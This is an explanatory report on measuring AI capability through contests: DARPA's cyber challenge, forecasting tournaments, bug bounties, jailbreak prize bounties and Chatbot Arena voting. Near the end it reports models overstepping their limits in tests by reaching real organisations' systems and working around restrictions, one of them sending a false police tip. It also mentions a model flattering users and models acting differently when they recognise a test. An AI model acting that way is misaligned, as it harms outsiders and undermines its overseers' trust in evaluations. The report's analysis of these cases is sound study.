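Teams did other work only to improve their scores. Duplicate patches reduced a team's accuracy, although duplicate proofs did not. When the organisers announced their final rules on duplicates, 42-b3yond-6ug built two new components to decide which patches to submit. According to lkmidas, the team finished them very close to the deadline, which made testing "a nightmare".

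Theori misjudged the accuracy multiplier, which lowered its score by 16.3 points. Only 32% of its patches were correct, mostly because it submitted bursts of bad ones on a few challenges. Without the deduction, it would have finished second instead of third and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

### One final and many breakdowns

The table combines Zhang and colleagues' figures for scores, patch accuracy and spending.

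| Team | Total score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Patches correct | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 32% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 75% | $39,800 |
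| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 33% | $7,800 |

Second and third place were 8.7 points apart. A team could earn about 12 points from a single flaw by quickly proving it, patching it and linking the proof to the patch, so one more success by the third-place team could have reversed the order. Each system ran only once, so we can't measure how much the scores would vary if the final were repeated.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to system stability. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then stopped gaining points after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. The likely cause was Wireshark, which needs about a terabyte of disk space when compiled for all its tests. Lacrosse's system stopped working when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. Even the winner's system failed on every challenge based on one Java project,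 which contained seven of the planted flaws.

42-b3yond-6ug came second on points for proofs but sixth overall, because a bug in how its system submitted patches lost it most of its patch points. If it had earned patch points in the same proportion to its proofs as Team Atlanta, it would have had about 151 patch points instead of 14, enough for second place. The team had made stability its guiding principle after the semifinal, where it scored nothing on some challenges because its system could not compile the software. The rushed work on patch submission may have contributed to the later bug, though lkmidas does not make that connection.

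These failures matter to an organisation that wants to run such a system unattended, since a system that fills its disk and stops is no use. But they make the scores a poor measure of how well the underlying methods find and repair flaws. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating a high score as evidence that a method works, but a low score as ambiguous. They estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

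### After the prizes

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day DARPA announced the winners. Running one of these systems as it ran in the final takes a large cluster of computers and hundreds of dollars per challenge, which is too much for many small projects. Trail of Bits now offers a version of its system, Buttercup, that can run on a single laptop.

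DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. These results show that the teams could find many flaws that had not been planted for a contest. But the count of 83 cannot be compared with the 86% from the final, because the teams proposed which projects to examine and nobody knows how many flaws they missed.

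They had to change their systems to do so. The contest versions looked for planted flaws in software packaged in a standard way, and sent their findings to a scoring program. Maintainers need reports that people can read, and their software is packaged in many different ways. For a project on medical devices with the US Department of Health and Human Services, Trail of Bits drew on its contest experience but built an entirely new system, because device software usually comes as machine code without the source.

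Theori sells a service based on its system under the name Xint, but had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators did not understand how the tools would work in their setting, while others were interested but could not get permission. In September 2026, DARPA selected Xint.io to look for flaws in messaging applications for military communications (*DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications*, Business Wire, 2026).

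### General-purpose agents on the same flaws

The contest systems took up to two years to build. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested whether ordinary coding agents could now do as well at patching. The team tried ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026 on the 63 planted flaws, with default settings and up to three attempts per flaw.

The best combination correctly patched about 45 flaws (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). Claude Code with a model from early 2025 patched 33 (52%). That figure counts a flaw as patched if any of three runs succeeded, while each 2026 combination had only one run, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

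The agents had an easier job than the seven finalists' systems. They received an input that triggered each crash, whereas the finalists' systems had to find the flaws first, while handling several challenges at once. One general-purpose agent appears to have overtaken all seven finalists, who patched 43 planted flaws between them, but the results are not directly comparable. Still, the test suggests that a specially built patching system is less of an advantage than it was in 2025. Zhang and colleagues also paid only about $120 in model fees for all three of Claude Code's runs.

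Even with the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed the automated checks were wrong. Having another agent choose among patches from three different agents helped somewhat, because a bad patch is easier to recognise next to a better one.

Stronger models have appeared since February. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which is designed to find and patch flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Its results on the contest's flaws would be hard to interpret, because DARPA has invited anyone to download and reuse the challenges. They are now a fixed public test set that developers may already have included in training data.

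## Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting questions don't need to be kept secret, as DARPA's planted flaws did, because nobody knows the answers yet. No training data can contain the winner of next month's election, for example. On such questions, the best AI and human forecasters now perform so similarly that telling which are better would take far more questions than a tournament season provides. An entrant can also get a respectable score by repeating other forecasters' predictions.

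### Future events and past ones

Epoch AI notes that asking about unknown outcomes removes the risk of training contamination. However, developers must wait for the outcomes to score the forecasts. Those who want faster results test their systems on past events, using a model whose training data ends before the event and a search tool that returns only web pages from before the event. Either precaution can fail, because a developer may be wrong about when the training data ends, and a web page dated March may include a correction added in June.

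*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from the forecasting website Metaculus, discusses AIA Forecaster, a system that scored slightly better than the median of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) on two past rounds of a tournament called ForecastBench. Its developers found that 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date. At that rate, a system that reads 50 results per question would meet at least one leak on more than half the questions, if the leaks were spread evenly. Metaculus thinks these developers handled the problem better than anyone else who has claimed to match superforecasters, but it still does not consider the claim proven.

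### The Brier score

Most forecasting research uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6. They score 0.04 and 0.16 respectively if it happens, and 0.64 and 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

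If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error. It is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. The second term is luck that no forecaster can remove. On events with a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster has an average score of 0.21.

The size of that second term determines how far AI could surpass the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because humans are already close to the limit. Results that show AI matching trained humans are compatible with this prediction, which only a clear and lasting AI lead would refute.

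### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and a worse score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute also reported that the median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters' lead was 0.017 by spring 2026 and projected that the best model would match them in November.

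Parity came sooner, at least by the institute's own measure. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would often differ by at least this much. For the others, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

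The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the latest models. Comparing raw scores would be misleading because one set of questions may be harder. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, the 39 superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 settled market questions and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017.

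Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a human score from 2024 may not show how well humans would forecast now. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the point is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists it among its own caveats. The bias could go either way. Superforecasters with today's tools might do better than they did in 2024, but market prices may have become harder to beat now that AI systems trade in the markets. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

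### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters (Pros) answered 99 of them. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

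Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the Pros with those of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the comparison questions would not affect which bots were chosen.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better. The table's last column shows each average as an equivalent single forecast.

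| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast where the Pros correctly say 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 80% |

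*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports the summer result. Its p-value of 0.935 implies the interval in the last row, which is wide enough to include bots that would forecast 75% where the Pros forecast 80%, and bots that would forecast 85%. The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, but the data cannot show whether they or the Pros are ahead now.

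Individually, people still rank somewhat higher than bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, since all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of a bot winning the summer season at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 20 August, with the season still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points to the top human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, but compares such results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that bots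 have caught up. The autumn season runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

Two humans and two bots from the spring's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, which would be unlikely if rankings in the Cup depended only on luck. But Preseen-Chestnut, one of the spring's leading bots, had dropped to 40th.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose that the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on one question has a standard deviation of 0.15, and that one forecaster is better by 0.01 on average. This is a real difference in skill, equal to the average gap, on events with a 70% chance, between a forecaster who always says 70% and one who always says 60%.

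With n independent questions, the 95% interval for the average difference extends 1.96 × 0.15/√n on either side of the estimate. For this to be 0.01, n must be

(1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860

Even with 860 questions, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. The tournament would need about 1,760 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

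AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past events, and the superforecasters scored 0.111. Measuring a gap of 0.003 this precisely would take about 9,600 questions at the same standard deviation. The developers also tested the system live on 64 markets, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus.

Metaculus has the same difficulty. Judging by the spring interval, it would need about 800 shared questions to measure a gap of 1.25 points to within 1.25 points, which would take nearly three years at 99 questions a season and three seasons a year. The top ten spring bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points against the field, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so the prize money depended on a ranking that another set of questions might well have changed.

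All this assumes independent questions. Ten questions about which party will win each of ten states are closer to one question, because a national swing would settle most of them together. If the score differences within a group of k questions have a correlation of r, the group is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two, and a tournament made up of such groups would need about 4,700 questions to do the work of 860. ForecastBench asks for up to eight forecasts on each of its data series, so its question count overstates the evidence in the same way. Metaculus gives some linked questions in its bot tournament less weight.

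### Nearly settled questions and borrowed forecasts

Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Such questions reveal little about skill. If an event that everyone expects does happen, forecasts of 0.97 and 0.99 score 0.0009 and 0.0001. If half the questions show no difference between two forecasters, a tournament needs about twice as many questions to distinguish them.

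Entrants in ForecastBench also see the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's published index, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. ForecastBench's own test models scored a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

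Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026, 204 scored no better than the copier. A stricter test compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which no entrant had been shown. None reliably beat that price after correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Good Judgment points to one model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices. Dominus adds that this resemblance does not prove copying, since a model could also look up a live price or arrive at the same forecast independently.

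People who want a forecast may not care whether a system relied on a prediction market to make it, but such a system is least useful for questions that have no market, where people most need another source. Tournaments also ask few conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the election results will happen. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least equal to top humans on traditional questions and asks how far this success extends to other kinds.

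### Results that arrive after the model has gone

A new entry appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. The institute publishes a preliminary ranking after about ten days, but it covers only questions generated from data series. Metaculus stopped asking its spring questions in April 2026, and its analysis appeared on 2 September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). By then the summer tournament had also stopped opening new questions. Developers may also change their bots during a season, including by switching to a newer model, so a bot's final score can be an average over several systems.

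Shorter tournaments give faster but noisier results. Metaculus runs a two-week contest called MiniBench with about 60 questions. With the standard deviation used above, the interval for a difference in Brier scores would extend almost 0.04 on either side, about twice the superforecasters' lead in spring 2026.

### Trading contests

A trading contest gives each AI system some money and ranks the systems by profit. This seems to discourage borrowing forecasts, since a system whose forecast matches the market price has no expected profit, but profit is an even noisier score.

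Suppose ten systems trade shares for three months, and each one's return has a standard deviation of 40% a year, or 20% over the contest. If none of them has any skill and their results are independent, the winner will be up by about 31% on average. A system with a real advantage of ten percentage points a year would gain only 2.5 points over the contest, and would beat any given unskilled rival about 54% of the time. Measuring its advantage to within ten points a year would take about 61 years. Skill is even harder to identify in real contests, because the entrants all trade in the same market. If most of them buy technology shares and those shares rise, those entrants will all look skilled.

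The founder of one AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that its system had made 25% more than the stock market with a market-neutral portfolio. The bets in such a portfolio offset each other, so luck about whether the whole market rises or falls has little effect. Preseen's founder reported turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If the money came from hundreds of small, unrelated bets, luck is a poor explanation, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over that many. But both founders were describing their own products, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

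Profit also depends on who takes the other side of the bet. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the bot had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and similar bots had begun to compete for the rest.

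## Bug bounties

Bug hunters do better where few others are competing, which makes it harder to use bug bounties to measure AI. An AI system can be the hunter, judged by the flaws it reports that companies accept, or the target, judged by the flaws that outsiders find in it. Bounties have produced good evidence that AI systems can find real flaws, but much weaker evidence about how many flaws remain.

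### XBOW at the top of HackerOne

Companies use the website HackerOne to publish bounties and handle incoming reports. In 2025, an AI system called XBOW, which attacks websites to find their weaknesses, took first place in HackerOne's US ranking. Its developers had already tested it on practice challenges and on 104 scenarios of their own. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) calls these tests an excellent start but artificial. Real websites were more varied, and their owners would decide which findings were valid.

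XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports, although the categories add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged (acknowledged, but mostly not fixed) | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 | 20% |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

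The company also writes that website owners confirmed every submission as a real problem. That cannot be right, because owners accepted 433 of the 886 reports with a decision, or 49%. Counting duplicates, most of which are probably real flaws too, raises the share to 72%.

These rates reflect the work of both XBOW and its staff. XBOW's security team reviewed each report before sending it, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The team also withdrew most of the 36 "not applicable" reports.

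HackerOne ranks hunters by reputation points. Under the current rules, set out in its *Reputation*, a hunter gains 7 points for an accepted report and none for an informative one. A hunter loses 5 points for a "not applicable" report, unless they withdraw it, and 10 for spam. If the company pays a bounty, the hunter gets another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with the company's average.

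An accepted report with a top bounty therefore earns 57 points, and eight accepted reports with no bounty earn 56. XBOW's 303 triaged reports came mostly from disclosure programmes, which typically invite reports without paying for them. Hunters who live on bounties have little reason to search there, so XBOW probably faced less competition. It also chose its own targets, using software to pick the most promising websites.

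XBOW's first place is good evidence that it could find many real flaws across many websites. Owners rated a third of the flaws from one 90-day period as high or critical in severity. But the ranking doesn't show that XBOW finds what the best human hunters miss, or how it would do on a website it did not choose. HackerOne also calculates each hunter's average points per report and per bounty. These averages would be a better measure of quality, because sending more reports does not in itself raise them, but XBOW's account gives neither. The system came first worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, and the company then stopped pursuing the ranking.

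### The flood of reports at curl

The file transfer tool curl, one of the programs in DARPA's contest, had its own bug bounty. In mid-2025 it was receiving about two reports a week, according to Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop*. About 20% were worthless reports written by AI, and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, shows one false report in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). It cited a function that did not exist and described a crash that did not happen.

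A bounty encourages such reports when they take almost no effort to write. If each report has a 1% chance of earning $500, the sender can expect an average of $5 per report. If each takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 100 hours checking 100 reports.

LWN describes what Stenberg tried before curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them in public, which helped only a little. curl had also received useful AI-assisted reports. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an article in which Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections.

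The false reports then practically disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published in April, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026). At those rates, curl went from about one genuine vulnerability every ten weeks to about one a week. Maintainers also had to read more of the other reports, about six a week, up from about two.

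Ending payments may have driven away people who submitted guesses, but AI models were improving in the same months. People at more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better models are therefore the more likely explanation for most of the improvement.

For part of October, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that people had used AI for all of the hundreds of recent reports, and that the reports were typically accurate. They were also far too long, and often treated an ordinary bug as a vulnerability.

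Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. He calls the change a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw

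Shortly afterwards, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

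The scanner's confirmation rate was lower than that of the spring's reporters, who had 15% to 16% of their reports confirmed, but curl had since decided to stop counting very unlikely problems as vulnerabilities. If, under the old standard, curl would have counted just two of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, the scanner's rate would have been 7 out of 45, or 16%. The share of reports accepted always depends partly on who judges them, and overloaded judges have good reason to become stricter.

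Other organisations have limited who can report or which reports a person reads. Node.js, a widely used programming tool, received over 30 reports in a month and then required established hunters to average at least one reputation point per report. An accepted report earns 7 points and one that is not applicable loses 5, so a hunter with only those two outcomes needs at least half of them accepted. Elastic, a software company, uses an AI system that rejects roughly 70% of its bounty reports before anyone tries to reproduce the flaw. Any genuine flaws in the rejected reports would be missing from later counts of what hunters found.

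### Bounty prices in a benchmark

Researchers can avoid burdening maintainers by testing AI on known flaws and using bounty prices to measure how important each flaw is. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses dollar values to measure the impact of AI attackers and defenders on real systems.

Weighting flaws by price can change which system looks better. Suppose a benchmark contains nine flaws worth $200 each and one worth $20,000. A system that finds only the nine $200 flaws has found 90% of the flaws but about 8% of their total value, while a system that finds only the $20,000 flaw has found 10% of the flaws and about 92% of the value.

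Researchers can calculate what share of the known flaws a system finds, as they can with DARPA's planted flaws, but published flaws carry a risk of contamination. The price of a flaw is an imperfect measure of its harm, since a rich company may pay more for a minor flaw than a volunteer project can pay for a serious one. The dollar total also differs from what the system would earn in a real bounty programme, where someone else may report a flaw first.

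### How many flaws remain

A live bounty has no list of known flaws, so nobody can tell what share the hunters have found. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model found one vulnerability. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. People kept looking, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, even though it had been reasonable to think that little was left.

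Much the same happened in August, when Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's scanner could find anything more. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE found six vulnerabilities within days. AISLE was advertising its own product, but both episodes suggest that an empty result shows only that a particular tool can find nothing more.

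Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many flaws remain unfound after two teams have looked for them.

Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in a program, another team finds 40, and 12 of these are the same. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 40 flaws are 40% of the total:

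total ≈ 30 × 40 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 19 even if the method's assumptions hold.

They usually don't hold, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. The program in this table would give the two teams exactly the same results:

| | Flaws in the program | Found by the first team | Found by the second team | Found by both |
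|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 44 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| Hard | 144 | 8 | 18 | 1 |
| Total | 188 | 30 | 40 | 12 |

Each team finds half of the easy flaws, so by chance both teams find the same quarter of them. Almost all the overlap comes from this group. The formula still gives 100 flaws, but the program has 188, so 130 remain undiscovered instead of 42.

In general, let N be the true number of flaws, and let p and q be the two teams' average chances of finding one. Let c be the covariance of those chances across flaws, which is positive when the flaws that are easy for one team tend to be easy for the other. The estimate then comes out at about

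N × pq / (pq + c)

This equals N only when c is zero, and it falls as c grows. Here p is 0.160, q is 0.213 and c is 0.030, so the estimate is a little over half of N. If the teams instead divide the program between them, they find few of the same flaws, so c is negative and the estimate is too high.

With AI hunters, c is probably large. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and Stenberg attributes curl's duplicates to several people running the same tools. Suppose two people run the same model, find 30 flaws each and have 28 in common. They have found 32 flaws between them, and the formula also estimates a total of 32, which would mean that none are left. A second team with different methods would make the estimate much more useful than a second run of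 the same model would.

### Prizes for getting past a model's safeguards

AI companies also offer bounties on their own models. Many models have safeguards meant to stop them from helping with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer all ten of its forbidden questions with one general method. It estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months. None of them succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

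Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week in February 2025, with eight levels to pass. The company estimated that 339 participants spent a combined 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, one of them with a single general method, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The hours make it possible to say what the first, unclaimed prize showed. If people succeed at an average rate of r times per hour, the chance of no success in T hours is

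e^(−rT)

If successes come at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours falls below 5% once rT exceeds 3. So if participants spend 3,000 hours without success, that is fairly strong evidence that people like them would succeed less than once per 1,000 hours. But at a rate just below that limit, a determined group of fifty people working full time for five weeks would put in 10,000 hours and could expect nearly ten successes.

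In the second test, participants found one general method of beating the safeguard in 3,700 hours. A safeguard beaten at that rate would have a 44% chance of getting through the first test unbeaten, so the results don't show that the prototype was stronger. The participants' skill also differed between the tests, since the second was open to the public.

A bounty may also go unclaimed because the prize is too small. If a general method takes 1,000 hours to find, a $15,000 prize works out at $15 an hour, which is less than most skilled people could earn elsewhere, and another hunter might claim it first. Someone who wanted the forbidden answers for their own use would not care about the prize, so an unclaimed bounty is better evidence about ordinary bounty hunters than about the people a safeguard most needs to stop.

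### Cathedral and the rules of scope

A bug bounty's scope rules list what outsiders may attack. A dispute between Anthropic and the security start-up Cathedral in October 2026 shows how much the findings can depend on those rules.

Cathedral said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test took place under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme and the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, staff records and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems. It said that it had cut off access the same day and that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

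Anthropic also said that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had not disclosed all its testing. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bug-bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and minimized its access to data.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to a supplier's. If so, a test limited to Anthropic's own software would have found nothing after several days, and the company's staff records would have been just as exposed. The "under 12 hours" figure describes only the successful attempt, so an estimate of the work a break-in takes would also need to include the days of failed attempts.

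A company cannot simply widen the scope to include its suppliers' software, because that software may also hold other customers' data and only the supplier can give permission to attack it. XBOW met similar limits on HackerOne. Many of its reports marked "informative" concerned programmes that excluded flaws in third-party software or certain types of attack, so some of the flaws it reported may have been real.

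### Tests on other people's systems

Tests can also involve people who never agreed to take part. According to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had reviewed 141,006 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models interacted with real organisations' systems when they should have been attacking simulated ones. Two of the three organisations reportedly had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

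Three cases in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. A benchmark with 500 tasks would have about a 1% chance of including such a case, so an AI company could easily miss this behaviour in small tests and still cause harm in large ones.

In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes further unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction when they should have stopped. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam, according to Fortune. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

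Testing on copies of websites protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. A copy includes only the pages and restrictions its developers thought to reproduce. It has no other users, and its layout doesn't change without warning. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the copy as a test. An agent that does well on copies could still mishandle an unfamiliar restriction on a live website, which is the kind of situation in which Anthropic's models had misbehaved.

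Bounty programmes offer a partial solution, because the owners of the systems consent to the tests and set limits. One programme that did not allow automated scanners removed XBOW. But owners still have to spend time reviewing reports. XBOW submitted 453 that were classed as duplicate, informative or not applicable, and somebody had to read all of these except the ones XBOW's staff withdrew in time. The maintainers of curl had asked for Anthropic's scan and paid nothing for it. After several days spent assessing 45 mostly trivial findings, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later scans were similar.

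## User approval: Chatbot Arena and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A chatbot user can judge an answer with one click, whereas a maintainer may need hours to judge a bug report. AI companies use these clicks to compare models, train them and decide which version to release. Clicks are decent evidence of which answer people prefer, but people sometimes prefer an answer that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users, even though users had liked it in tests.

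### A blind vote between two answers

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare chatbots for free. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can then vote for either answer, call it a tie or reject both (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it. Because visitors write their own questions, there is no fixed test set to leak.

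When Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, launched the site, they used the Elo rating system from chess. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe its replacement, the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. A model that beats strong opponents therefore gains more than one that beats weak opponents, and two models can be compared even if they have never met. On the scale the site uses, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of their contests:

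win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 30-point lead, this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.075)), so about 54% of voters with a preference would choose the higher-rated model. Detecting a 30-point lead with 80% probability would take about 1,050 votes directly comparing the two models, and detecting a 7-point lead would take about 19,000.

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having graduate students judge 160 of the same contests, using search engines to check facts. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Most of the difference came from voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

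Such mistakes make models look more alike than they are. GPT-4 Turbo beat a much weaker model, Llama 2 13B, in 81% of contests according to the voters and in 87% and 89% according to the two experts. On the rating scale, 81% corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' figures correspond to leads of between 330 and 370.

Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. These voters may ask different questions than a hospital or an insurance company would, so a high rating may not predict how well a model would work for such a buyer.

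### The best of ten equal variants

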